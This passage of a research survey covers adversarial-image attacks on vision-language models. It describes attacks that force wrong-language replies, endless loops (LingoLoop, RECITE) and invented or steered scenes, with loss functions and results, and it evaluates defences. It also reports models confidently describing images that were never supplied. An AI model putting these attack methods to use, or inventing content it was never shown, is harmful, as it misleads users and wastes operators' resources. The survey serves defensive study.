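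Nobody has published evidence that the flattened distribution includes several languages. The 50 tokens that the attack makes more equal could all be English. Of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary, 27,658 are Chinese or Japanese. If an attack made every token equally likely, the output would have an 18% chance of starting in one of those scripts, but real distributions are much less flat. The attack already calculates the 50 highest scores, so it would be easy to add up their probabilities by script and see whether the non-English share rises.

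There is decent evidence that text models sometimes pick a token in the wrong language when its probability is competitive, either by chance or because it ranks first. Most of this evidence comes from models that were supposed to write in a language other than English.

The evidence that later tokens follow the language of earlier ones is stronger, though it also comes from text models. Nie, Schmid and Schütze replaced only the token at the confusion point with the one the multilingual version of Llama 3 would have written, then let the original model continue. The line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. Oh and colleagues found that models which began in the wrong language almost never recovered, which is more relevant to an attack on the first token. In the middle of an answer, though, a model can write one stray foreign word and then continue in the original language.

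The image might also change the language without making the model uncertain. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) optimised images so that a model's answers would have a property chosen by the attacker, such as their language. Their images got LLaVA to answer in Spanish or French, which it didn't do when they asked in words.

One way to make such an image is to have ChatGPT write answers with the desired property, then use projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter the pixels so that the model is more likely to give those answers. The visual tokens then act like an instruction. The model's answers stay coherent and still describe the picture, unlike most of the output of an entropy attack. The Spanish and French answers show that altered pixels can control the language of an answer.

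An entropy attack could accidentally create a similar hidden instruction. If that instruction causes the switch, the first foreign token should have a high probability, whereas if the flattening causes it, that token should be one of many with similar probabilities. Hoscilowicz and Janicki don't report the token probabilities for the answers that switched language.

### Reducing wrong-language answers

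Several methods reduce language confusion in text models. The percentages in the table are comparable only within a row because the tests differ.

| Method | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding in place of temperature 1 | Command R | Word-level pass rate | 86.5 | 97.2 |
| Five example answers in the prompt | Command R base model | Line-level pass rate | 86.2 | 99.0 |
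| Fine-tuning with 10% non-English data | Command R base model | Line-level pass rate | 86.2 | 98.3 |
| Silencing 100 neurons | Llama 3 8B | Lines in the right language | 35.7 | 77.8 |
| Language Confusion Gate | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Answers with stray Latin text | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Training on 1,079 pairs of right- and wrong-language answers | OLMo 3.1 | English answers to mostly English prompts with Korean words | 57.4 | 66.3 |

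Some of these fixes can backfire. Fine-tuning the Command R base model on English data alone lowered its line-level pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%. Adding one example to the prompt helped the base model but cut the finished Command R's rate from 98.6% to 68.3%. Oh and colleagues also tried a prompt that explained how to work out the expected language. With this prompt, the share of answers in English rose from 21.7% to 96.5% for Gemini 3 Pro but fell from 75.2% to 26.0% for Qwen 2.5. Naming the language outright is simpler and worked for all five models in their study.

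Besides adding a vector, as Hinck and colleagues did, developers can change how they train the VLM. *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization* (2025) reports that mixing text-only multilingual data into the image training made English replies less common. The data had to include the target languages. Merging models reduced the problem further but somewhat lowered performance on other tasks.

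None of these studies tested its remedy on adversarial images. The Language Confusion Gate is perhaps the easiest to try, since it works during decoding and doesn't change the model's weights. It is a small network that uses the final hidden state to predict which groups of scripts are acceptable for the next token, and blocks Chinese, Japanese or Latin-script tokens when their group isn't acceptable. An attack that disturbs the hidden state could also mislead the gate. For English answers, an operator could instead block every token in another script, a fixed rule that an image can't change. This would keep the answer in Latin script, but the description of the image could be just as wrong.

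## Collapse into repetition or meaningless text

Collapse means that an output is no longer coherent text. Typically, the model loops, repeating the same words until it reaches its length limit. None of the outputs in Hoscilowicz and Janicki's tables is a loop, so the best evidence comes from attacks designed to make a VLM write as much as possible, and from text-only models, which loop even without an attack.

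### Loops, near-repetition and word salad

In an exact loop, the same sequence of tokens recurs without any change. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define it as a text $w$ in which, from some position $T$ onwards,

$$w_t = w_{t+n} \quad \text{for all } t \ge T$$

where $n$ is the length of the cycle in tokens. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, give the example of a text that repeats "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" over and over.

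In near-repetition, the model repeats a sentence pattern but changes the details. A caption might mention a man in a red hat, then a man in a blue hat, then a man in a green hat, and continue through forty such variations. The text is as useless as exact repetition, but a search for exact repeats finds little because no sentence occurs twice. Word salad, such as the "Oh, Pluto!" output, may not repeat at all, so a program that counts repeated words would not flag it.

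Length alone doesn't show that an output has collapsed, because long text can still be coherent. In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered images to make models keep writing, then asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B questions unrelated to the pictures. Asked for the largest ocean on Earth, the model named the Pacific, added a paragraph about its depth and its fish, and then suggested that by some definitions the Arctic might be larger. This answer was far too long and partly false, but mostly coherent. Asked for the planet closest to the Sun, the model began in the same way with Mercury but ended in a long string of hashtags that alternated between "#SpaceTravel" and "#SpaceScience".

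The term "in-context collapse", which dates from 2026, refers to a loss of accuracy when the prompt contains many worked examples. Some of the affected models still reply with well-formed labels, so their output has not collapsed into repetition or meaningless text.

Researchers usually report a loop rate, the share of outputs that contain a loop, but they define loops differently. Lee and colleagues find the repeated phrase that covers the most text and count the output as a loop if that phrase makes up most of it. For example, a ten-token sentence that occurs 15 times in 200 tokens covers 75% of them. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an output as a loop only if at most 20% of its tokens are distinct, it compresses to at most 12% of its original size, and it uses at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed. An output that loops for 1,000 tokens and then stops would count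 under the first definition but not the second, so loop rates from different studies aren't comparable.

### How a loop sustains itself

Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia-1.4B, a text-only model, the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences and let it continue them with greedy decoding. It fell into repetition in 82% of cases. Uncertainty may lead a model into a loop, but with each cycle the probability of the repeated tokens rose and the entropy of the next-token distribution fell, until the model was almost certain of every choice.

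Lee and colleagues separate the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. At a given point in the loop, let $a$ be the total probability of the tokens that continue it and $e$ the total probability of those that leave it, counting only tokens that the sampling method allows. The chance of staying for one more step is

$$\rho = \frac{a}{a+e}$$

If $R$ is the risk of entering, $\bar\rho$ is the highest value of $\rho$ anywhere in the loop, and an output must stay in the loop for $\ell$ steps to count as repetitive, then

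$$P(\text{repetitive output}) \le R \cdot \bar\rho^{\,\ell}$$

Suppose the risk of entering is 30% and an output needs 100 steps. If the chance of staying is 0.99 per step, the limit is 11%. If it is 0.95, the limit is only 0.2%. Halving the risk of entering would merely halve either figure. This is why it matters so much that repetition makes further repetition more probable: a small increase in $\rho$ has a huge effect over a hundred steps. (Strictly, the formula covers only the first entry. A model that leaves a loop and falls back into it gets another chance to stay.)

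Greedy decoding makes escape even harder, because the model can leave the loop only if some other token ranks first. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a Llama text model looped in 26.6% of outputs with greedy decoding and 5.9% with sampling. Removing some of the model's weights to reduce the computation it needs raised the rate with greedy decoding to more than 63%, even after further training, which fits the view that weaker models fall back on repetition.

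Many loops also depend on their first two tokens. Lee and colleagues returned to the point where each loop began, changed only the first two tokens, choosing from the model's two most probable candidates, and let the model continue. With greedy decoding, the loop rate fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. With sampling, it fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, but this result is less informative because sampling again would also have stopped some loops.

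Why doesn't the model drift out of a loop as the text gets longer? Xu and colleagues found that some attention heads (the parts of a layer that decide which earlier tokens to draw on) lock onto the most recent stretch of text. Many current models also encode position in such a way that the attention between two tokens depends on the distance between them and not on where they are in the text. If a loop has a period of $P$ tokens, the score $s_{t,i}$, which determines how much position $t$ draws on position $i$, hardly changes from one cycle to the next:

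$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

The model is therefore in almost the same situation as one cycle earlier and makes the same choice. This explains why a loop continues, but not why it starts.

### Training data or copying circuits

There are two main explanations for why models loop. The first is that web text contains a lot of repetition, and models learn to reproduce it during training. The second is that loops come from circuits inside the trained network, especially induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. This is useful in normal text because if "Ms Okafor" appeared earlier in a story, "Okafor" is a good guess the next time "Ms" appears. In a loop, the same mechanism keeps making the next word of the cycle more probable.

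Experiments support the data explanation. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on texts sorted by how repetitive they were. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. Li and colleagues also interfered with the models' attention to repeated words during training, to show that the data was a cause. Vera Zúñiga also cites a 2026 study by Aoyama and Wilcox, who found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since repetitive data may cause loops partly by producing the circuits.

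Mahaut and Franzon found that Pythia can produce the same loop in different ways. They took phrases that the model had looped on after ordinary text and gave it each phrase twice, with nothing else in the prompt. The model produced the same loops. After ordinary text, its confidence was high from the first cycle, and many attention heads each contributed a little. After the bare copies, its confidence started low and became high around the second cycle. A few heads contributed most of the effect, and some made the loop less likely.

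Two heads were active in both settings. After ordinary text, they peaked only when the output already contained two copies of the phrase. This suggests that some other process starts the loop and that copying by induction heads then helps to keep it going. The experiment doesn't show where any of these circuits came from, because the training data was the same throughout. It also covers only the Pythia family, and the smallest Pythia model relied on the same two heads in both settings.

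Vera Zúñiga compared how often 17 text models end up repeating one token forever. The test gives a model two random tokens, takes its most probable next token, drops the oldest of the three, and repeats. It was run from 96 starting pairs. Among models trained on the same collection of text, The Pile, four Pythia models got stuck on one token in between 37% and 80% of runs, and three GPT-Neo models in between 0% and 5%. Six of these seven models arrived most often at the same token, the line break, but only the Pythia models stayed there.

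So the training text and the size of a model don't alone determine whether it gets stuck. The comparison can't identify what does, because the model families also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and much else. Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that it also can't refute the training experiments, because it only observes finished models. A Pythia model trained on a version of The Pile with duplicates removed got stuck almost as often as the original (43% against 46%), but it was trained on much of that smaller collection twice, which reintroduced some repetition.

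The test also differs greatly from captioning. It detects only loops of a single token, and the model's context is limited to the last two tokens, whereas a VLM describing a picture has hundreds of tokens in its context. Adding nine tokens of prompt can change how a model behaves on the test, and with a window of 16 tokens, the share fell to zero in four of six models.

### Images that make a model loop

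The LingoLoop attack is designed to waste computing resources by making outputs as long as possible. Fu and colleagues first studied when models end a text by collecting captions of 10,000 ordinary photographs from each of four models and recording the kind of word or punctuation mark before each possible ending. The end-of-sequence token was much more probable after punctuation than after an adjective or adverb. The attack lowers this token's probability, mainly where a model would normally stop.

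They also found that looping outputs have smaller and less varied hidden states. Both size and variation fell as they replaced more of the clean images in a batch with loop-inducing ones, but this shows only that the two groups differ. A better test was to optimise images solely to shrink the hidden states. This raised the average output of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 68 tokens to 562, so shrinking the states does appear to lengthen the text. Optimising images to discourage the model from ending its text raised the average further, to 927 tokens, and combining the two aims gave 964. After a refinement to the optimisation, every output reached the limit of 1,024 tokens.

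The next table gives the average caption length, in tokens, for 200 photographs. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the models used greedy decoding with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Verbose Images is an earlier attack with the same aim.

| Model | Clean image | Random noise added | Verbose Images | LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 86 | 86 | 332 | 1,002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67 | 68 | 395 | 1,020 |
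| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89 | 88 | 346 | 798 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76 | 75 | 362 | 554 |

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the time per image rose from 2.2 to 32.9 seconds, and the energy per image rose from 430 to 7,091 joules. Random noise had almost no effect, so the increase depends on the pattern of the perturbation.

Fu and colleagues' headline figure, an output 367 times as long as normal, comes from a test in which they raised the output limit to about 32,000 tokens. The figure reflects that limit as much as the strength of the attack. At a limit of 1,024, the same model couldn't have exceeded about 16 times its normal length. The longer tests also show that these states aren't always permanent. The average output was about nine tenths of the maximum at a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but only about three quarters at 32,000, so some outputs must have ended on their own.

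The evidence that the attack transfers to other models is weaker. Images made on the 7B model raised the average output of Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 195 tokens to 357, but random noise alone raised it to 231. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 23% and 31% more words for these images than for images from Verbose Images. Longer descriptions don't necessarily contain loops, so these averages aren't evidence that the commercial models collapsed.

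Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured loops directly in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics* (September 2026). The residual stream is the running vector at each position of the text, to which every layer adds a contribution. Zhang and colleagues compared these contributions at matching points of successive cycles, such as one "hello" and the next in a loop that repeats "hello" and a comma.

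They scored each layer by how little its contributions changed and how stable this was across neighbouring layers. The best-scoring layer was one of the first four (0 to 3) in looping outputs, but around the middle of the network in normal outputs. As a control, they had Qwen2.5-VL-3B describe a picture and then repeat a word exactly ten times. The layer scores for this harmless repetition resembled those for normal text, which suggests the method detects more than repeated words, although the control used only five prompts.

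These findings are fairly consistent with Xu and colleagues' account, in which the model returns to nearly the same state in every cycle. Fu and colleagues instead measured the size of the hidden states. Zhang and colleagues found that the size of the attention updates in the first two layers was within the normal range, so smaller values alone don't explain the early signal.

They also tested whether the early signal matters, using a text attack called GCG, which adds a string of odd tokens to the prompt. At the first layer, they replaced selected parts of the residual stream in looping runs with values from normal runs, and 80% of the loops stopped. Replacing an equal number of randomly chosen parts stopped 40%, so much of the effect may come from any disturbance at that layer. When they added the difference between looping and normal values to normal runs, the output broke off after two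 tokens on average but didn't loop. The early signal seems to help maintain a loop but not to be enough to start one.

These attacks are designed to produce long or repetitive output, while the attack of Hoscilowicz and Janicki is designed to make the model uncertain about the first token. An entropy attack can still cause a loop if the disturbed model happens to repeat a phrase and the repetition reinforces itself. Kim and colleagues saw repetitive phrases from the LLaVA models under a universal perturbation that targeted only the image encoder, so an attack can cause loops without being designed to. But LingoLoop also discourages the model from ending its text, so loops under an entropy attack may be shorter, and the rates for one attack can't be used to estimate the other's.

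### Remedies and their costs

Zhang and colleagues compared several remedies on images made with RECITE, an attack that optimises an image to make the model repeat a token. Each cell below gives the loop rate and the average output length in tokens.

| Model | No defence | Length limit | No-repeat rule | Residual-stream intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 92%, 1,866 | 92%, 390 | 4%, 18 | 16%, 422 |
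| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100%, 4,096 | 100%, 62 | 0%, 40 | 0%, 62 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 88%, 3,611 | 88%, 182 | 0%, 35 | 8%, 363 |

Zhang and colleagues kept only images that had made the model loop in an earlier check, so the rates without a defence don't measure how often the attack succeeds. All the rates are multiples of 4%, and the unrounded lengths are multiples of 0.04, so each cell is probably based on 25 outputs, and a difference of four percentage points would be a single output.

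A length limit only saves computing time. It makes loops shorter but no less frequent. In normal use, accuracy on questions with short answers stayed at 80.5%, but the limit will cut off any legitimate answer that exceeds it.

A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, but it did not stop LingoLoop. Fu and colleagues tried three strengths on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the attacked outputs reached 1,024 tokens every time. The strongest setting also lengthened normal captions from 68 tokens to 81. Sampling doesn't help much either, since the attacked outputs still averaged more than 1,000 tokens at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0. In Mahaut and Franzon's tests on text models, top-p sampling with p below 0.5 left nearly all outputs repetitive, although the repeated phrases often changed.

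The no-repeat rule, which forbids any sequence of a set number of tokens from occurring twice, gives the best figures in the table. It did much worse in Fu and colleagues' test, where attacked outputs still ran to 1,024 tokens despite a ban on repeated pairs. That ban makes an exact loop impossible, so the model must have been producing something else, perhaps word salad, but Fu and colleagues report only the length. The results probably differ because the attacks do. RECITE depends on a repeated token, so the rule breaks it, whereas LingoLoop also makes the model unlikely to stop.

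The two studies also differ on how much the rule harms normal output. In Zhang and colleagues' normal tests, accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 80.25%. In Fu and colleagues' test, normal captions tripled in length, from 68 tokens to 207. Captions are more likely than short answers to need the same pair of tokens twice. Because the rule allows even a common pair such as "of the" only once, it forces the model into odd, roundabout wording.

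The residual-stream intervention weakens 5% of the stream's components at one early layer. Over eight combinations of model and attack, including text attacks, it lowered the loop rate by an average of 57 percentage points (written as "57%" in the abstract). The drop was 76 to 100 points for the image attacks but 4 points for one of the text attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Normal accuracy fell from 80.5% to 80.0%. The operator needs the model's weights and has to calibrate the method for each model with examples of loops.

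A lower loop rate doesn't guarantee a useful answer. With the intervention, LLaVA-1.5's replies to one text attack contained no loops but averaged fewer than five tokens. These replies may be short correct answers or nearly empty, and the loop rate would be the same in either case. Results also depend on the choice of internal edit. AUSteer, a method that adjusts individual activations, lowered normal accuracy to 68.25% and raised one of Qwen's loop rates from 32% to 84%.

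LoopGuard edits the KV cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens to save time. It checks whether the last 256 tokens have few distinct words, compress well and include a run of tokens chosen with near certainty. If these signs of repetition persist, LoopGuard deletes the repeated stretch from the cache and keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text and a little of the recent text.

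Xu and colleagues tested the method on two small text models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, with prompts designed to provoke loops. Loop rates fell from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%. When the method monitored only certainty, 35.4% of outputs still looped, so the other signals matter. On an ordinary test of combining facts from long documents, the score rose slightly, from 50.5 to 53.6. By contrast, a common memory-saving technique, which keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, made loops slightly more frequent and cut the score to 33.7. Repeated tokens receive a lot of attention, so this technique keeps them and discards the rest of the text.

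Xu and colleagues say LoopGuard may miss text that repeats its meaning in different words, such as the caption about hats. It also acts late, mostly between 800 and 1,300 tokens, long after an ordinary caption would have ended. They didn't test it with images. LLaVA-1.5 has hundreds of visual tokens near the start of its sequence, so a reset that keeps only the first 32 tokens and a sample of the rest could delete much of the picture along with the loop.

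## Delusional output and subtle error

In delusional output, the model confidently describes things that aren't in the image. In a subtle error, it recognizes the general kind of image but gives a wrong or empty description of the content. Both read like normal answers, so a user who can't see the image has no obvious reason to doubt them.

Besides the soccer match, the false scenes that Hoscilowicz and Janicki got from commercial models include a vending machine from GPT-4o, a map of central Europe from GPT-5, and a subway car from GPT-o3. Several other errors produce similar text:

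| Error | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional output | An adversarial version of a website screenshot | A description of a soccer match |
| Subtle error | An adversarial version of a website screenshot | "A website", with headlines that aren't there |
| Object hallucination | An ordinary photo of a kitchen | A correct description plus a kettle that isn't there |
| Successful targeted attack | An altered photo of a tank | A description of an ambulance |
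| Mirage | No image | The number on a licence plate |

Object hallucination is an everyday error that leaves most of the description true. It overlaps with subtle error, because one wrong detail in the caption of an attacked image could be called either. To find out whether the attack caused the mistake, a tester has to check whether the model also makes it on the clean image.

The tank example comes from *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026). If nobody had chosen the ambulance in advance, the same reply would be delusional output. A tester therefore can't tell a targeted reply from a delusional one by the text alone, and needs to know what the attacker was optimising for.

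A mirage differs from delusional output because the model never received the image it is answering about. If it answers "red" when asked the color of a bus, it may be right, whereas delusional output is false by definition.

### Two meanings of "confident"

A description can be called confident because its wording has no hedges, such as "possibly", or because the model assigned its words a high probability. Suppose a model assigns "soccer" a probability of 0.3, "hockey" 0.25, "rugby" 0.25 and "tennis" 0.2. If it samples "soccer", the caption reads "a soccer match", as it would if the probability had been 0.99.

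Hoscilowicz and Janicki judged the commercial models by their wording, so their results show confidence only in the first sense.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photo of a mole, and told it that an image was attached when none was. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. Some replies reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but more named a disease. The disease varied from run to run, even though a single reply could sound certain.

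### Descriptions of images that were never supplied

Asadi and colleagues define a mirage as an answer that describes a non-existent visual input without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging an assumption. To measure how often models produce mirages, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, and asked the questions without supplying any images. The set has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, licence plates, birds, paintings and circuit diagrams.

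GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the leading models of late 2025. The mirage rate averaged more than 60% across the models, and some newer versions had higher rates than the ones they replaced.

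Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on mirage rates. Asadi and colleagues added an instruction common in model evaluations, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." This raised most of the models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%, even though there was no visual evidence. The public chat websites produced fewer mirages than the interfaces for developers, but stating in the prompt that there was one attachment largely removed this advantage.

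The invented details are often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When Asadi and colleagues asked which celestial object an image showed, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars, GPT-4.1 described Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon.

The judging rule is fairly crude. It would count an empty or irrelevant reply as a mirage, because it doesn't mention a missing image, but would not count a detailed invention that contains the word "possibly". The questions also presuppose an image. Where a question could be read as general knowledge, Asadi and colleagues added "Answer based on the image", which may have raised the mirage rate. Still, the examples leave little doubt that the effect is real.

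Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because models can answer many benchmark questions without the images. The next table gives percentage accuracy without and with images. The percentages without images are calculated from the numbers of correct answers that Asadi and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 47.9 → 76.0 | 49.6 → 68.0 | 44.6 → 81.0 |
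| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9 → 65.5 | 49.2 → 65.9 | 37.9 → 77.8 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8 → 61.5 | 44.9 → 63.5 | 32.1 → 68.8 |

These questions are multiple-choice, so random guessing would get some of them right, about 25% on MMMU-Pro. The models did much better than that.

Asadi and colleagues claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the additional accuracy from supplying them. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on the two medical and scientific sets. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% without images and gained another 36.7 points with them. (The counts come from a later part of the study, so they may be from separate runs.)

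GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model which behaves as if it had an image can use patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it is deliberately guessing. That is possible, but the new prompt also asked the model to write down its reasons, which may have affected the result.

### Did the attack put the scene there?

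If models invent scenes when they receive no image, the content of a false scene described under attack may not come from the perturbation. The attack may only destroy the usable content of the picture, after which the language model invents something plausible. Alternatively, the altered pixels may produce visual tokens that resemble those of a different scene, such as a soccer match, in which case the model is describing what it received.

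Tests with blank images show that the first explanation is realistic. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about pictures but showed it black images instead. The model answered as if the black image supported the question 73.9% of the time. With a real picture from an unrelated field, the rate was 23.7%. The 72-billion-weight model from the same family had a lower overall rate on unsuitable images, but it still answered 28.1% of them in this way.

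Newer commercial models also have this problem. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque et al., 2026) tested 14 VLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on suitable images, two kinds of unrelated image and black images. It reports mirage rates from 57.3% to 75.0%. Only three quarters of the inputs were unsuitable, so 75.0% is the highest possible rate, and even the best model accepted about 76% of the unsuitable inputs. The paper's "Blank/Noise" condition contains only black images, so the results don't show how models respond to noise.

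Both studies use "mirage" more broadly than Asadi and colleagues, to include unsupported answers about blank or unrelated images. They also count mirages differently, since the main judge that Ahmed and colleagues use doesn't count replies that correctly describe the unrelated image. When Ahmed and colleagues switched to a judge that saw only the text, mirage rates for their unmodified models rose from 45.0–88.2% to 70.0–97.9%.

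There is also evidence that models don't always invent things when they lack visual information. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested models from three families, including Qwen3-VL. When given blank images with questions from POPE, which ask whether a certain object is present, the models answered "No" almost every time. Ordinary changes to real images, such as rotation, also made false "Yes" answers less common.

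The form of the question probably explains much of the difference. "Is there a dog?" allows a safe default answer, whereas "What breed is the dog?" presupposes a dog. The prompt in the commercial tests, "Describe this image", falls in between. A model can answer it truthfully by writing that the image is black or noisy, as Gemini 3.0 did when given noise. The high mirage rates for specific questions therefore may not apply to the attack.

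Random noise of the same strength and a blank image, with the same prompt and several replies for each, would help separate the explanations:

| Test | If the model is filling a gap | If the perturbation supplies the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise or a blank image | About as many false scenes | Far fewer false scenes |
| The same adversarial image many times | The scene varies | The same scene keeps returning |
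| The same perturbation with its pixels shuffled | False scenes continue | The scene disappears |

Adversarial images might also produce false scenes more often than noise does, but a different scene each time. That would mean the perturbation makes the model more likely to invent a scene but doesn't determine which one. Shuffling the pixel changes is useful because it preserves their sizes while destroying the pattern the attack found.

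Existing results give only weak evidence on whether adversarial images remove content or add a particular scene. VT-Attack's varied captions suggest that it removes content. GPT-o3's inventions in the confusion study include a "Cell factory" display, a subway car and an ATM, but these could come from different adversarial images, so they don't show that the description of a single image varies.

### Attacks that do steer the description

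A small perturbation can certainly supply a new scene when an attacker designs it to. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, altered one picture so that Qwen3-VL would describe another. They had full access to the model, and they made the visual token at each position as similar as possible to the token at the same position in the target picture:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{|S|\,N}\sum_{s \in S}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(f_s^{(i)}(x+\delta),\ f_s^{(i)}(x_{tgt})\big)$$

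Here $x$ is the original picture, $x_{tgt}$ is the target, $f_s^{(i)}$ is the vector at position $i$, and $S$ contains the four sequences of visual vectors that Qwen3-VL feeds into its language model. The attack covers all four, so it changes all the visual information the language model receives.

An attack on a picture counted as successful only if the model, in answer to separate questions, named the target object as the main one, confirmed that it was present, and denied that the original object was present. The table compares the share of the 469 altered pictures that met all three conditions with the share where the model merely confirmed that the target was present.

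| Budget ε | Confirmed the target | Passed the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

Between these stages, the model often merged the two pictures into one plausible scene, which Zhang and colleagues call semantic fusion. In one example, the original picture shows a dog and sunlit stone steps, and the target shows a tabby cat. The model described the cat lying on the steps. Such merging can happen even when an image passes the whole test, because the questions cover only the main objects.

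The study also shows that an attack can remove a scene without adding another. Zhang and colleagues adapted PA-Attack, which targets the visual representation as a whole instead of each position. With a pixel-change budget of 16/255, the model's output denied that the original object was there in 31% of cases but named the target in only about 0.5%. The confusion attack has no target picture, so the success of the position-by-position attack doesn't show that the confusion attack also adds a scene. It does show that the amount of pixel change is no obstacle, because the images given to the commercial models had no limit on it.

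An attack can also make a model produce more false content without controlling what that content is. The attack in *Mirage in the Eyes* exploits attention sinks, which are tokens that most later tokens draw on heavily. In LLaVA-1.5, up to 73.5% of these sinks are words or punctuation marks with little meaning, such as articles and commas. Captions tended to fit the image less well after a sink. *Mirage in the Eyes* attributes this to training examples, which often begin with a description and end with a loose summary or associations, so models learn to use a sink at the transition.

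In each round, the attack lets the model write a caption and finds the generated token whose hidden state is most similar to the average over the whole input. It then changes the pixels to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{attn} + \alpha\,\max\big(0,\ \sigma - \mathrm{Sim}(h_{idx}, \bar h)\big)$$

The first term falls as later tokens pay more attention to the chosen token. The second falls as that token's hidden state $h_{idx}$ becomes more similar to the input average $\bar h$, until the similarity reaches a set level $\sigma$. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two. In one example, the photo showed a man with a bowl of cereal. By round 10, LLaVA-1.5 described him as holding the bowl, and by round 18 it described a woman holding a box of cereal.

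This study includes a random-noise control. The next table gives the percentage of caption sentences that GPT-4 judged to contain a hallucination, with the noise and the attack both at 8/255.

| Model | Clean image | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9 | 60.9 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6 | 57.4 | 65.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1 | 58.7 | 64.6 |
| Shikra | 53.0 | 51.8 | 56.3 |

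The attack beat random noise by 4.6 to 7.7 percentage points, so its pattern seems to matter. At 2/255, however, noise did about as well as the attack on Shikra and slightly better on MiniGPT-4. The increases were also small given that more than half the sentences about clean images already contained an error. Most of the added errors are probably ordinary object hallucinations rather than wholly invented scenes. The attack also transferred modestly to two commercial models from 2024, raising the share of hallucinated words by 3.4% for GPT-4o mini and 5.3% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

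### Why subtle errors are easy to miss

The cereal caption also contains a subtle error. It correctly mentions a person, a dining table and a bowl of cereal, so someone who glanced at the photo might accept it. *Mirage in the Eyes* reports that GPT-4's ratings of fluency and naturalness stayed high under the attack, so poor writing wouldn't reveal the error either. Earlier attacks, by contrast, often destroyed the meaning of the whole image, according to *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026). Anyone who compares the reply with the picture notices that quickly.

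Automatic scores can miss such errors too. Suppose the correct caption is "A red number 42 bus is waiting outside the station" and the attacked model writes "24" instead of "42". Nine of the ten words match, and a test that checks only the topic will pass the second caption, although a passenger who relied on it would look for the wrong bus.

Scores for targeted attacks have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual measures test whether the target's content appears in the reply, but not whether the original content is gone. A reply that mentions both the cat and the dog can therefore score well. Their three questions correct this for the main objects, but a test for subtle errors also needs questions about details such as numbers, names, colours and positions.

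A correct answer to a broad question is also weak evidence that the model still represents the image properly. Wani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-2B sometimes kept the same answer on a multiple-choice test while its internal state changed considerably. Text written over an image moved that state by an average of 78% of the typical distance between the states for two unrelated images, though the size of the shift varied very widely. A model can still pick the same one of four options after a change that would make a detailed description wrong.

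The confusion study could have missed subtle errors in the commercial models' replies, because it counted only clearly unrelated descriptions as successes. Hoscilowicz and Janicki report that the models described the website accurately at a budget of 0.01, but they don't report how closely they checked the text on the page. A reply that recognised the website but invented a headline could have been recorded as showing no confusion effect.

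An uninformative reply is another kind of subtle error. "A web page with text and pictures" contains no false statement, so a check for hallucinations won't flag it, but an agent couldn't use it to find a button. Testers can catch this by checking how many of the important facts a reply includes as well as how many of its claims are true.

### Training models to decline

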